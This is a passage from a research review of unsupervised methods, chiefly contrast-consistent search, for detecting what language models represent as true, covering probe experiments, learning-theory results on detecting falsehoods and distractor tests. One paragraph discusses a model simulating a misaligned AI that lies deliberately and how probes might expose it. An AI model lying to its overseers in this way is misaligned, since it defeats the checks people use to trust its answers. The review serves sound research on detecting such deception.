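*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) shows experimentally how loosely the CCS loss constrains a real linear probe. Roger used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. He trained up to 20 CCS probes one after another, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, so that none could reuse an earlier probe's direction.

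Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. For a probe trained on all of UnifiedQA's datasets together, removing the first direction reduced accuracy from 92% to 91%. Even untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets, although scoring them in whichever orientation was more accurate raised this figure. Roger concluded that there are many "truth-like" features and that it might be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs. Combinations of the 20 directions often work too, so he estimated that choosing among them would take at least 20 bits of information, enough to pick one option out of about a million.

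In a reply to the post, Burns objected that different directions need not give different answers. A simple example supports him. Suppose a model has two activations that are both near +1 for true statements and near −1 for false ones. One probe reads only the first activation and another reads only the second. Their directions are at right angles, but they classify every statement the same way because the two activations carry the same information.

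Two of Roger's other results fit this explanation. When he started CCS from different random weights without forbidding any directions, it found roughly the same direction each time. When he used labels to find the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, and removed only that direction, the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50%. The probes' accuracies also limit how often they can disagree. If one probe is wrong on 8% of questions and another on 9%, they can disagree on at most 17%. Roger's probes were therefore nothing like the arbitrary labellings in the theorems. But he didn't measure how often they disagreed, and the questions on which good probes disagree may be the ones that matter in real use.

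Roger's results on new questions are stronger evidence against the idea that CCS works because it finds consistent probabilities. On questions outside the training set, the probes' loss was sometimes higher than the 0.20 from always guessing 0.4. The probes had overfitted, and often rated both the "Yes" and the "No" text as true or both as false. They were still accurate because they usually gave the right answer a higher probability of being true than the wrong one. Roger recommends more training data or stronger limits on the weights.

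Burns considered this less important, because an unsupervised method can always train on the questions of interest, which would avoid the problem of new questions. But a flexible probe can fit almost any answers to the questions it trains on, which would now include the ones people care about.

### A parallel in image models

Image researchers had earlier run into the same kind of problem. They wanted a model to discover the separate factors behind a collection of pictures, such as an object's position, size and colour, without labels. A representation that gives each factor its own number is called disentangled. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the pictures alone cannot guarantee a disentangled representation.

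Suppose a dot's horizontal and vertical positions vary independently across a set of pictures, each following the same bell curve. The natural factors are "how far right" and "how far up", but the dot's positions along the two diagonals also describe each picture. These two numbers are independent too, follow the same bell curve and generate exactly the same collection of pictures. Moving the dot to the right changes both diagonal numbers, so each of them mixes the two original factors. No method that has only the pictures can tell which description is intended. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with smooth distributions, and shows there are always infinitely many such alternatives.

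The theorem rules out a guarantee of success, but a well-chosen method might still work in practice by exploiting the structure of real pictures. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to affect the results more than the choice of method. Some models were well disentangled, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels.

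*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* makes this comparison too. It is a fair one because, in both cases, many solutions score equally well on the criterion that a method optimizes, and something else has to select the right one. The image experiments also suggest that even if some probe, layer or prompt does find truth, a user without labels may have no way of knowing which one does.

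### Learning only from true statements

Karbasi and colleagues approach the problem from the theory of learning, and their result isn't tied to a particular detector. They describe a game between a detector and an adversary. There is a list of candidate "worlds", each of which is a set containing all the statements that would be true in it. The list may be infinite. The game then goes as follows:

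1. The adversary secretly chooses one candidate, K, as the real world. It also chooses a set G, the statements that the language model can produce.
2. The adversary reveals the statements in K one at a time, in any order and with repetitions if it likes. Every statement in K has to appear eventually.
3. After each one, the detector may check whether particular statements belong to particular candidates or to G. It then reports either that everything in G is true or that G contains a falsehood.

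The detector succeeds if, from some point on, all its reports are correct. It doesn't have to identify that point, and it has unlimited time and computing power. A list of candidates is detectable if a single detector succeeds for every K, every G and every order.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a list is detectable exactly when a learner could work out from the same stream which candidate is K. Identifying K in this way is called language identification in the limit, where a "language" is a set of strings. Mark Gold introduced this task in 1967 as a model of how someone might learn a language from examples.

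One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. The identifier eventually settles on K. The detector goes through all possible statements in order, checking a few more at each step, and reports a falsehood if it finds a statement that is in G but not in the identifier's current guess. If G contains a falsehood, the search eventually reaches it.

The other, less obvious half turns a detector into an identifier. The identifier treats each candidate as if it were the output of a language model and runs the detector on it. It then guesses the first candidate on the list that contains every statement revealed so far and that the detector reports as free of falsehoods. Candidates that lack some true statement drop out when that statement appears. Candidates that contain all of K and something more never drop out this way, but their extra statements are false, so the detector eventually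 rejects them.

In 1980, Dana Angluin showed that the identifiable lists are those in which every candidate has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. Once the whole tell-tale has appeared, a learner can guess that candidate without the risk that the truth is one of the smaller ones.

Some infinite lists satisfy this condition. Let the candidates be the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number i is a tell-tale for the multiples of i, because any candidate that includes i also includes all multiples of i. A learner can guess the multiples of the smallest number it has received. If K is the even numbers, the guess is correct as soon as 2 appears and never changes after that. A detector based on this learner would accept a model that outputs only multiples of 4 and reject one that outputs multiples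 of 3.

### A case that no detector can settle

The classic hard list contains the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers from 1 upwards. The number n can represent the statement "a tower of n bricks will stand". The finite sets then correspond to different limits on the tower's height, and the infinite set to no limit. If the model outputs every whole number from 1 upwards, all its outputs are true when K is the infinite set, but some are false when K is any of the finite sets.

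The adversary begins by revealing 1 and then repeats two phases:

1. **Wait.** It repeats the numbers revealed so far, 1 to n, until the detector reports a falsehood. The detector must do this eventually. If it never did, the stream would be a complete listing of {1, …, n}, and the detector would be wrong forever.
2. **Advance.** It reveals n + 1, n + 2 and so on, at least one new number, until the detector reports that everything is true. The detector must do this eventually too. If it never did, the stream would list all the whole numbers, and the detector would again be wrong forever.

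A detector that gets stuck in either phase fails. If it never gets stuck, every whole number eventually appears, so K is the set of all whole numbers and the correct report is that everything is true. But the detector keeps returning to the opposite report, so it fails too.

The adversary can choose K at the start and still react to the detector, because the detector is a fixed procedure and the adversary can work out the whole exchange in advance. Different detectors may need different choices of K, as *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) points out for a similar construction.

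The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale in Angluin's sense, because any finite selection from it has a largest number m and is also contained in the smaller candidate {1, …, m}. Even after a million true statements, the detector therefore can't determine whether the list is about to end.

### Adding labelled falsehoods

The second theorem by Karbasi and colleagues changes one rule so that the adversary reveals every possible statement, true and false, each with a correct label. Every list of candidates then becomes detectable, including the hard one.

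The detector's winning strategy is to report that everything is true until it sees a statement labelled "false" that the model can also produce, and to report a falsehood from then on. Such a statement never appears if the model produces only truths, but if the model can produce a falsehood, one eventually does. The detector therefore changes its answer at most once. In the hard case with K = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, the number 6 eventually appears with the label "false", and the model outputs 6, so the detector reports a falsehood.

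Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert feedback, especially labelled false examples, is essential for detecting hallucinations, and that this helps to explain why training on human ratings works. The two theorems contrast sharply, but they don't support so strong a conclusion. The strategy succeeds by waiting for someone to label a falsehood that the model can produce. It never predicts whether an unlabelled statement is true, which is what a detector is for. The strategy also requires every label to be correct. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs and whether it could tolerate labelling errors.

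### What the impossibility result leaves open

The detector in the first game isn't label-free in the sense used here, because every statement it receives is guaranteed to be true, which amounts to a ground-truth label on each one. It has no examples of falsehoods. A label-free detector has no guarantee about any statement, but it usually has an unlabelled mixture of true and false ones, and the model's activations or predictions.

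If the adversary in the game revealed all possible statements without labels, the stream could be identical for every K, so it would carry no information about which K was real. Any success without labels must therefore come from the model. Pretraining on human writing may have left traces of truth in its activations, but the game has no counterpart to these. Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications, such as unlimited computation and error-free data, make the negative result more convincing, since real detectors have neither. That is right for those two, but leaving out the model's internal states removes the evidence that label-free methods use.

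Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, study a game closer to contrast pairs, in which the learner receives pairs of statements and knows that exactly one of each pair is true, but not which. If we draw each statement as a point and each pair as a line between two points, every connected group of points has two possible labellings, each the reverse of the other. Ordinary contrast pairs are not connected to one another, so N questions leave N independent choices and 2ᴺ labellings. This is another way to derive the first CCS theorem. If the pairs overlapped enough to connect all the statements, only two labellings would be left, and choosing between them would be the orientation problem.

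The learner can sometimes use the list of candidates to make that choice. Suppose it knows that exactly one statement in the world is false. Every correct pair must then include that statement, so the one that keeps recurring is false. This works even if finitely many pairs are wrong. A learner that receives single statements, supposedly all true, would fail on the same list after one error. With error-free data the advantage is reversed. Li and colleagues prove that true statements alone then identify every list that pairs can identify, and some others (leaving aside worlds in which everything is true or everything is false, where no such pairs exist). So pairs can sometimes be more useful than true examples, but they help only when the learner already knows something about how truth is distributed.

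The first game also treats a model that can produce even one falsehood the same as one that is usually wrong. This matters more than the adversary's choice of order, because Karbasi and colleagues say that their results still hold when the statements arrive at random. In the hard case, suppose the model outputs the number n with probability 1/2ⁿ and K is {1, …, 30}. The model can produce infinitely many different falsehoods, but on average fewer than one in a billion of its outputs is false. A detector that wrongly reported "everything is true" would hardly ever mislead anyone. Karbasi and colleagues also leave open whether a detector can learn from true statements alone if it only has to notice when falsehoods exceed some threshold.

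Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make this point about the related theorem that every language model must answer infinitely many questions wrongly. They prove that the probability of a wrong answer can still be made arbitrarily small, because even an infinite set of questions can be very unlikely to come up. But their proof relies on a program that memorizes a huge number of questions with acceptable answers, so it doesn't remove the need for labels.

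## What do detectors find when something stands out more than truth?

The CCS theorems show that a probe for any yes-or-no property can reach the lowest possible loss, but they don't show whether ordinary training would ever produce such a probe. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* tested this in 2023 by adding a second property, unrelated to the right answers, to the texts and checking which property the detectors picked up. The models it used are now old, but other researchers have since repeated the experiments on newer ones and built harder tests.

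### Banana and Shed

The detectors' task was to classify film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative. The researchers turned each review into a contrast pair, in which one text ended by calling the review's sentiment "positive" and the other ended by calling it "negative". They then added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half.

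They trained three label-free detectors on activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80: CCS, the top principal component and two-cluster k-means. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, the numbers that determine its starting point. For comparison, they tested a probe with random weights and a probe trained on ground-truth labels.

On the original prompts, all three label-free detectors classified most reviews correctly. With the extra words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to about chance (50%). The top principal component and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The result for CCS depended on the random seed, and many of the 50 probes separated the two words perfectly.

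Burns and colleagues had kept only the probe with the lowest loss out of ten. This would have hidden this variation, but it would not have reliably selected a probe for sentiment.

The labelled probe still worked well, which suggests that the reviews' sentiment was present in the activations. However, the researchers measured its accuracy on the reviews it was trained on, where a linear probe can score well without finding a general pattern. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* provides better evidence from a later repeat with Mistral-7B. A probe trained on labels for 70% of the reviews correctly classified 94% of the rest, despite the added words. CCS averaged 53% on the same task and the top principal component 51%.

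The added words didn't always distract the detectors. When Chinchilla chose between two topics for a text, the right choice varied along the top principal component and the added word along the second. The two simpler detectors therefore still found the topic, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. On film reviews, the added words had much the same effect with T5, one of the models Burns and colleagues used, as with Chinchilla. A version of T5 further trained on instructions was more resistant, though some of its CCS probes still found the added word.

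### How can a word in both texts mislead a probe?

These results are puzzling at first because both texts in a pair end in the same word. Taking the difference between the texts should cancel out the word's effect, and a probe that output 1 for every "Banana" text would have a high consistency loss.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers the explanation that a model may represent the combination of two features separately from the features themselves. In an invented example, one activation is +3 when a text contains either "positive" and "Banana" or "negative" and "Shed", and −3 for the other two combinations. A second activation is +1 when the text describes the review correctly and −1 when it doesn't. The table gives both activations for four reviews, with the "positive" text first in each cell.

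| Review | Added word | Truth activation | Combined activation | Difference in truth | Difference in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | +1, −1 | +3, −3 | +2 | +6 |
| Negative | Banana | −1, +1 | +3, −3 | −2 | +6 |
| Positive | Shed | +1, −1 | −3, +3 | +2 | −6 |
| Negative | Shed | −1, +1 | −3, +3 | −2 | −6 |

Both activations already average zero in each of the two groups, so subtracting the group averages, as CCS does, changes nothing. The combined activation has opposite values within every pair, as the consistency loss requires, and it is further from zero than the truth activation. Its differences within pairs also vary more, so the top principal component aligns with the combined activation and sorts the reviews by their added word.

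The paper cites evidence from other experiments that language models represent such combinations, even ones with no obvious use, like "positive and Banana or negative and Shed". CCS itself relies on a combination of this kind. A text is true if its last word matches the review, so the truth activation in the table combines the review's sentiment with the word "positive" or "negative". Subtracting more averages across the whole dataset therefore wouldn't remove only the unwanted combination.

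### Alice's opinion

The second experiment in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* replaced the random words "banana" and "shed" with something more natural, the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt introduced her as an expert on film reviews and added that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. After the review came Alice's opinion that it was positive or negative, which the researchers had chosen at random. The question "What do you think?" came next, followed by "I think it is positive" in one text of the pair and "I think it is negative" in the other.

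All three label-free detectors now predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's actual sentiment badly. CCS's results varied less across seeds than in the first experiment and no longer fell into two groups. A plot of the activations along their three main axes showed two large groups of reviews, separated by Alice's opinion. Each contained smaller groups separated by actual sentiment, which was therefore visible but less prominent. The problem occurred in every layer of Chinchilla tested.

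Most other combinations of models and datasets gave similar results. For the instruction-trained version of T5, stating Alice's opinion once had too little effect, so the researchers repeated it in different words, up to seven times. With enough repetition, the detectors predicted Alice's opinion for this model too.

It is tempting to conclude that the detectors had found a representation of Alice's beliefs, but the researchers point out a simpler possibility in a footnote. The probe may only detect whether the words "positive" and "negative" match. If Alice's opinion is "positive", the text ending in "positive" contains a match and the other text doesn't. A probe that gives 1 to a match and 0 to a mismatch therefore answers "positive" whenever Alice does. The two explanations predict the same output for every review, so no accuracy figure from this experiment can decide between them. (A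 third experiment, which only implied Alice's opinion, bears more directly on whose beliefs a detector finds.)

The result is also harder to interpret because the prompt states that everyone copies Alice's answers. A model trained to predict text should therefore predict that the next speaker will copy her too, which makes her opinion the most natural way to complete "I think it is". A detector that finds her opinion is still useless for judging the review, but unlike one that finds "Banana", it may have found the answer that the prompt called for.

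Alice's opinion also interferes with detection much less in some models than in others. In the repeat with Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 56% accuracy on the reviews, but few of its probes tracked Alice's opinion, and most tracked neither her opinion nor the review's. The top principal component classified about 68% of reviews correctly. In the other models in the repeat, Alice's opinion often interfered, though less than in the original experiment.

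### Removing distractions by clustering

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes a remedy, which changes how the activations are prepared and leaves the detectors themselves alone:

1. For each contrast pair, average the activations of the two texts. This keeps whatever the texts share, such as the word "Banana", and cancels whatever is opposite in them.
2. Sort these averages into clusters of similar pairs. The researchers used an algorithm that works out the number of clusters for itself.
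3. Within each cluster, compute the average of the "positive" texts and the average of the "negative" texts, and subtract each from its own group. Then divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Train CCS or find the top principal component as usual.

In the table above, this would put the two "Banana" reviews in one cluster and the two "Shed" reviews in another. Both "positive" texts in the "Banana" cluster have a combined activation of +3. Their average is +3, so subtracting it leaves 0. The same happens to the "negative" texts and to the other cluster, and the combined activation disappears. The truth activation survives because each cluster contains one positive and one negative review, whose values average to zero. (The example leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

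The method depends on the average of a pair containing no information about the right answer. The researchers believe that this holds in practice but want it investigated further. It may not hold, because both texts contain the whole review, so their average could easily reflect whether the review is favourable. If the algorithm grouped the favourable reviews together, every "positive" text in that cluster would be true. Subtracting the cluster's average would then remove the truth activation along with everything else. The method also works only if the distraction forms recognisable clusters.

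The researchers tested it with 50 fits of each detector on Mistral-7B. They used clusters only in training and prepared the test reviews in the usual way, so the probe had to work on activations that still contained the distraction.

| Detector | Added words, usual method | Added words, with clusters | Alice's opinion, usual method | Alice's opinion, with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
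| Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Labelled probe | 94% | not applicable | 85% | not applicable |

Three of the four gains are large or close most of the gap to the labelled probe, but clustering hardly changed the top principal component's score with Alice's opinion. The method usually helped in the five other models, though less with Alice's opinion than with the added words. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it made the detectors worse at ignoring Alice's opinion. The researchers also say the method doesn't help distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

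These conditions favoured clustering because each distraction had exactly two forms, the researchers assigned them at random, and every text in a group contained the same word or sentence. A subtler distraction might not produce clusters.

### The 2026 stress test

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on distractions closer to those a user might meet. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning. The training data had no labels and no information about which distractions it contained. The researchers compared the methods with simple baselines and with ceilings, which are versions given ground-truth labels for the task.

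| Role | Prompting | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No examples, or examples with random labels | Random weights |
| Label-free method | Bootstrapping (self-labelled examples) | CCS, top principal component |
| Easy-to-hard method | None | Trained on labelled comparisons of two numbers |
| Ceiling | Examples with ground-truth labels | Trained on ground-truth labels for the task |

The study also tried combining many probes and adding easy labels to CCS, which helped in places but not reliably.

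#### Mathematics with added distractions

The first dataset used GSM8K problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. The researchers then added one of three features to the problems, choosing at random which of the two solutions it would favour:

- **An agreeing character:** the prompt mentions that a professor gave a certain answer, which matches one of the solutions.
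- **Punctuation:** one solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- **Tense:** one solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present.

None of the features was related to which solution was correct, so a detector that followed one of them completely would be right half the time. The professor's answer lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points compared with the unmodified problems. Altering the punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and altering the tense changed it by less than 2.

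Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor has the largest effect because agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. That may be right, but a professor's answer, unlike an exclamation mark, is also normally evidence about which solution is correct. Someone unsure of the mathematics would sensibly give it some weight, and the prompt doesn't reveal that this professor is right only half the time. Some of the 10 points may therefore come from reasonable trust in an expert. Separating the effect of trust from that of salience would require a feature that is equally prominent but irrelevant to the answer. The "Banana" experiment used such a feature and showed that it can still mislead a detector, but the experiment involved other models and a different task.

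The researchers also tried cluster normalization on the problems with the professor, but it didn't appreciably improve either CCS or the top principal component. They didn't run it on the other datasets. It may have failed because the professor gives a different number in every problem. No word or phrase marks the problems where the professor agrees with the first solution, so these problems may not be similar enough to form a cluster. The algorithm could instead have grouped problems by subject, for example, which would leave the distraction in place.

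The same detail makes this experiment a somewhat better test than Alice's of whether detectors follow opinions. The professor states a number and the texts end in "True" or "False", so a repeated word such as "positive" can't explain the result. The model has to connect the professor's number with one of the two solutions, but it could do this by matching identical numbers, without representing anyone's opinion.

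#### Political claims

Distractions that researchers add themselves are always a little artificial, but political stance occurs naturally in LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement in the test was labelled for whether it is factually correct and whether its stance is left-wing, and the two labels were uncorrelated. The researchers ran every method twice, prompting the model once about the stance and once about the facts.

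When the prompt asked about stance, all the methods agreed more with the stance labels than with the factual ones, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all of them still agreed more with the stance labels. The only exceptions were ensembles, which combined the scores of many principal components. Choosing the wrong orientation can't explain these results, because the researchers used labels to orient the unsupervised probes.

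This result is worrying because people disagree about political claims and might want an independent check on them. If there were no labels to test the detector against, its list of which statements were left-wing would look like a set of fact-checks.

The labelled ceilings are a fairer standard here than perfect accuracy, which may overstate how well the methods could have done. A statement's political leaning is often apparent from its wording, but whether it is true may depend on a budget figure or a voting record. A model with 8 billion parameters probably doesn't know many of these facts.

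#### Offensive comments

The third dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from a news site. The model had to judge a claim about each comment, either that it was toxic or that it was sexually explicit. When the claim was about toxicity, the methods' predictions mostly matched the toxicity labels. When it was about sexual explicitness, the predictions of all but one of the label-free and easy-to-hard methods matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

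The exception was bootstrapping, which had failed on the political statements. The ensembles of principal components had avoided the political distraction but failed on this one. A user with a new dataset and no labels would therefore have no good reason to prefer either method.

The claim "this comment is sexually explicit" can be true or false, even though neither property in this test is truth in the everyday sense. A detector that answers according to toxicity gets the claim wrong whenever a comment is toxic but not sexually explicit, or the reverse. The test shows that the prompt's wording only weakly controls which property a detector picks up, although users without labels have no other way to control it.

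#### A distraction that nobody added

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, give an example that arose by accident. In another part of the study, the methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They did poorly even when the training set contained equal numbers of both, and the researchers attribute this partly to features such as the length of the text. Safe and malicious sequences were of similar length, so a detector that sorted them by length would reveal almost nothing about whether they were safe. (The study also examined unequal training sets and questions that have no right answer, which cause problems of their own.)

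### Can anyone measure salience beforehand?

The claim that detectors find the most salient feature explains their results only if researchers can tell which feature is most salient without looking at what the detectors found. In the stress test, they can't. Because the methods followed political leaning, Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that it is more salient than factual correctness. The same reasoning would have led them to call factual correctness more salient if the methods had found that instead.

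*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* defines a feature as salient if the activations vary a lot along its direction, which researchers could check in advance. For these detectors, the relevant variation is in the differences between the activations for the two texts of a pair. The top principal component finds the most salient feature by definition, because it is the direction of greatest variation. For CCS, this is an empirical prediction, and it does not always hold. When Schouten and Bloem took activations from the full stop after the answer, truth lay along the second principal component or a later one, but most CCS probes still found it.

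The definition also doesn't cover every method in the stress test. Prompting without examples is applied to one statement at a time, so how much a feature varies across the dataset can't affect it. The easy-to-hard probe gets its direction from comparisons of numbers, before it is applied to any political statements. Both kinds of method still followed political leaning, so the cause must lie partly in how the model processes each statement. Perhaps the model's estimate of whether a claim is correct already depends on the claim's politics. If so, better ways of searching the activations for a direction would not correct it.

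Some evidence suggests that salience is more than a label for whatever feature a detector finds. In the Alice experiment, the researchers controlled how often the prompt repeated her opinion, and in the more resistant model the detectors tracked her opinion only when the prompt repeated it often enough. The topic-classification result with Chinchilla also fits the definition of salience, because the two simpler detectors ignored "Banana" and "Shed" where the words varied along only the second principal component.

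A user can measure the salience of a suspected distraction without truth labels. To check the added words, they would average the difference between the two texts of a pair over the "Banana" reviews and again over the "Shed" reviews, then compare the two averages. In the table above, these averages are +6 and −6 for the combined activation, a gap of 12. The gap between the averages for positive and negative reviews is only 4 on the truth activation, but computing it requires the labels the user lacks. The user could therefore rank the suspected distractions against one another but couldn't tell whether truth ranks above or below them.

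Checking the detector's output is easier. If its answers match the statements' political leaning 95% of the time, it has probably found political leaning. This check needs only labels for leaning, which are cheaper to collect than fact-checks. The result is ambiguous when the suspected feature is related to the truth, as a professor's opinion usually is. It also applies only to the model and prompt wording tested, since Alice misled Chinchilla's detectors far more than Mistral's. The user must also suspect the right feature. Canavan and colleagues warn that a dataset may contain features that stand out to a model but that people cannot detect, and nobody could label those.

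## Whose beliefs does a detector find?

Detectors picked up Alice's opinion and the political leaning of claims instead of whether the claims were true, and both reflect what somebody believes. Representing people's beliefs helps a model predict text. For example, a model can better predict how a post on an astrology forum continues if it represents what the writer believes about star signs, whether or not the writer is right.

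Each person's beliefs are also roughly consistent. Someone who accepts that Mercury's position affects their mood will usually reject the claim that it doesn't, so their answers pass the negation test just as true answers do. Adding more logical rules helps only a little. Suppose that one of three people accepts claims A and B, another accepts only A, and the third accepts only B. Most accept A and most accept B, but only one accepts "A and B". A rule about "and" would therefore exclude the majority opinion, but not the beliefs of any one of the three, because each person is consistent. This supports a prediction in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that methods with more consistency rules could still pick up the beliefs of characters that a model simulates.

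### An opinion that nobody stated

The same study tested whether detectors would follow a character, Alice, whose views the prompt described only in general terms. The task was to choose which of two topics, such as "Company" or "Animal", fits a short text. Each prompt began with three examples that Alice had answered. In the default version, she got all three right. In the modified version, she was right about an album but wrong about two companies, and the prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly when the text is about a company. A fourth text followed, with Alice choosing option 1 in one half of the contrast pair and option 2 in the other.

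Half of these final texts were about companies. The researchers used labels for the other half to orient each detector, so a detector that followed Alice would do well on those texts and badly on the company texts. With Chinchilla, this happened for almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. The top principal component and k-means mostly found the right topic. But a plot of the activations showed the company texts clearly separated from the rest, so these methods could also have picked up that difference.

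The effect did not appear in the other two models. The instruction-trained version of T5 gave accurate detectors for all topics. With the original T5, CCS was about 60% accurate on the other topics and much better on companies, whichever prompt the researchers used. CCS had probably learned to recognize companies.

Nobody states an opinion about the fourth text, so a repeated word such as "positive" can't explain the Chinchilla result. But the experiment is still ambiguous, because the last line reports what Alice says, and the prompt has explained that she avoids the right answer for companies. For those texts, the wrong topic correctly completes the sentence about her. A probe that matches Alice's answers may therefore be classifying that sentence correctly, while one that finds the right topic isn't measuring whether the last line is true. A simple rule against choosing "Company" would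 also produce nearly the same answers.

### How many truth-like features are there?

Burns had anticipated the problem in 2022 and argued that it was probably solvable. The argument has four steps:

1. A very capable model will consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth. For a random claim, it helps to estimate whether the claim is true and whether people would think so. It rarely helps to estimate whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt mentions him.
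2. Researchers can list these features. They find one with a method like CCS, then search for another that is also consistent but uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
3. One feature on the list is what the model itself represents as true. Burns expected that picking it out would take one to three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.
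4. This information can come from something other than labels. On questions that only a superhuman model can answer, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while the model's own should be confident.

Burns also considered a model that represents what a misaligned AI, one with harmful goals, would say. That feature might be just as confident as the one for the model's own beliefs. But if the simulated AI has to lie deliberately, its representations should contain signs of when it is lying. Those representations should therefore be better than the model's honest ones at predicting where the two features disagree.

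In *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, Huben (2022) argued that language models are good at role-play, so they might have hundreds of truth-like features, such as the beliefs of a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist or a superhuman liberal. These features would disagree in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might produce a stronger signal, but wanted to see this tested. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* similarly objects that the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people are all useful for predicting internet text.

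The number of features matters less than this exchange suggests. Choosing one of 300 candidates takes about 8.2 bits (log₂ 300), fewer than the ten that Burns was prepared to accept. It is harder to find all the candidates and to get the information needed to choose the right one. A question with a known answer provides at most one bit, when half the candidates get it wrong, so a modest number of labelled questions could eliminate most characters with mistaken views. But they couldn't distinguish the model's own beliefs from those of a well-informed person, because the two agree wherever people can check the answer. Telling the direct translator from the human simulator is difficult for the same reason.

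The objections also don't fully answer Burns's first step. Burns accepted that a prompt can make a model represent a particular person's view, and every Alice prompt does that. The experiments therefore don't show that models represent hundreds of viewpoints when the prompt mentions none of them. Roger's 20 probes don't show this either, because probes with different directions can give nearly the same answers. Measuring the number of truth-like features would require counting the distinct sets of answers that probes give on ordinary prompts, which none of these studies did.

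The fourth step is weaker because people are often confident when they are wrong, so a feature for human opinion may not stay near 50% on difficult questions. CCS would also make the test harder to apply, because its confidence loss pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1. *Still no lie detector for language models* points out that a probe that gives a pair 0.6 and 0.4 can reduce its loss by giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead, however unsure the model is. A CCS probe for human opinion could therefore look confident even where people are undecided.

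### Testing probes on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tested labelled and label-free probes on LLaMA 30B, a Meta model from 2023. For the labelled probes, they used seven collections of true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. They trained small neural networks on six collections and tested them on the seventh. They also tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then trained new probes on all seven collections and on labelled negations from a different subject. The table shows the range of accuracy across three layers.

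| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get roughly 18% of the negated facts right, because it would be wrong wherever it had classified the original correctly. The actual scores lie between that figure and chance, which suggests that the probes responded only weakly to the negation. They may have detected something like whether the words in a statement belong together. Even the extra training, which included the original version of every test statement, raised accuracy only slightly above chance.

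The researchers then trained CCS on pairs of a statement and its negation. The probes achieved losses between 0.003 and 0.013, far below the 0.20 that a probe would get by always answering 0.4, but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At two of the three layers, the probe had learned only to detect negation, giving the original statements an average probability of at least 0.97 and the negated ones at most 0.04.

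Subtracting the group averages is supposed to prevent this, but the reported probes were small neural networks, which can respond to differences other than the averages, such as how widely each group is spread. Levinstein and Herrmann tried several other settings without getting better accuracy. Their results show that a CCS probe can have a very low loss and still be nearly useless. They tested only the last layers of one model, so the results don't rule out that its activations represent truth.

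Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that coherence can't isolate truth also covers mixtures of truth and opinion. For any statement x,

P(x is true and commonly believed) + P(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1

The equation is correct, but it doesn't quite describe CCS, which applies the same property to a statement and to its negation. Under CCS, "true and commonly believed" can be less coherent than "true", although the equation makes them seem equally coherent. Suppose most people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The claim is false, and its negation is true but not commonly believed. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would reject both, giving a consistency loss of 1. CCS can therefore rule out some mixtures of truth and opinion, but not majority opinion itself.

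### Do language models have beliefs of their own?

Asking whose beliefs a detector finds assumes that the model might have some. Critics argue that a program trained only to predict the next token can't have beliefs about the world. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that tracking the truth may help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies. But accurate beliefs aren't useful in every situation, so they consider whether models have beliefs a largely empirical question.

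The investor argument applies at least as well to representing other people's beliefs, since what people believe shapes what they write. We therefore can't tell from the usefulness of beliefs whether a probe finds the truth or a common opinion.

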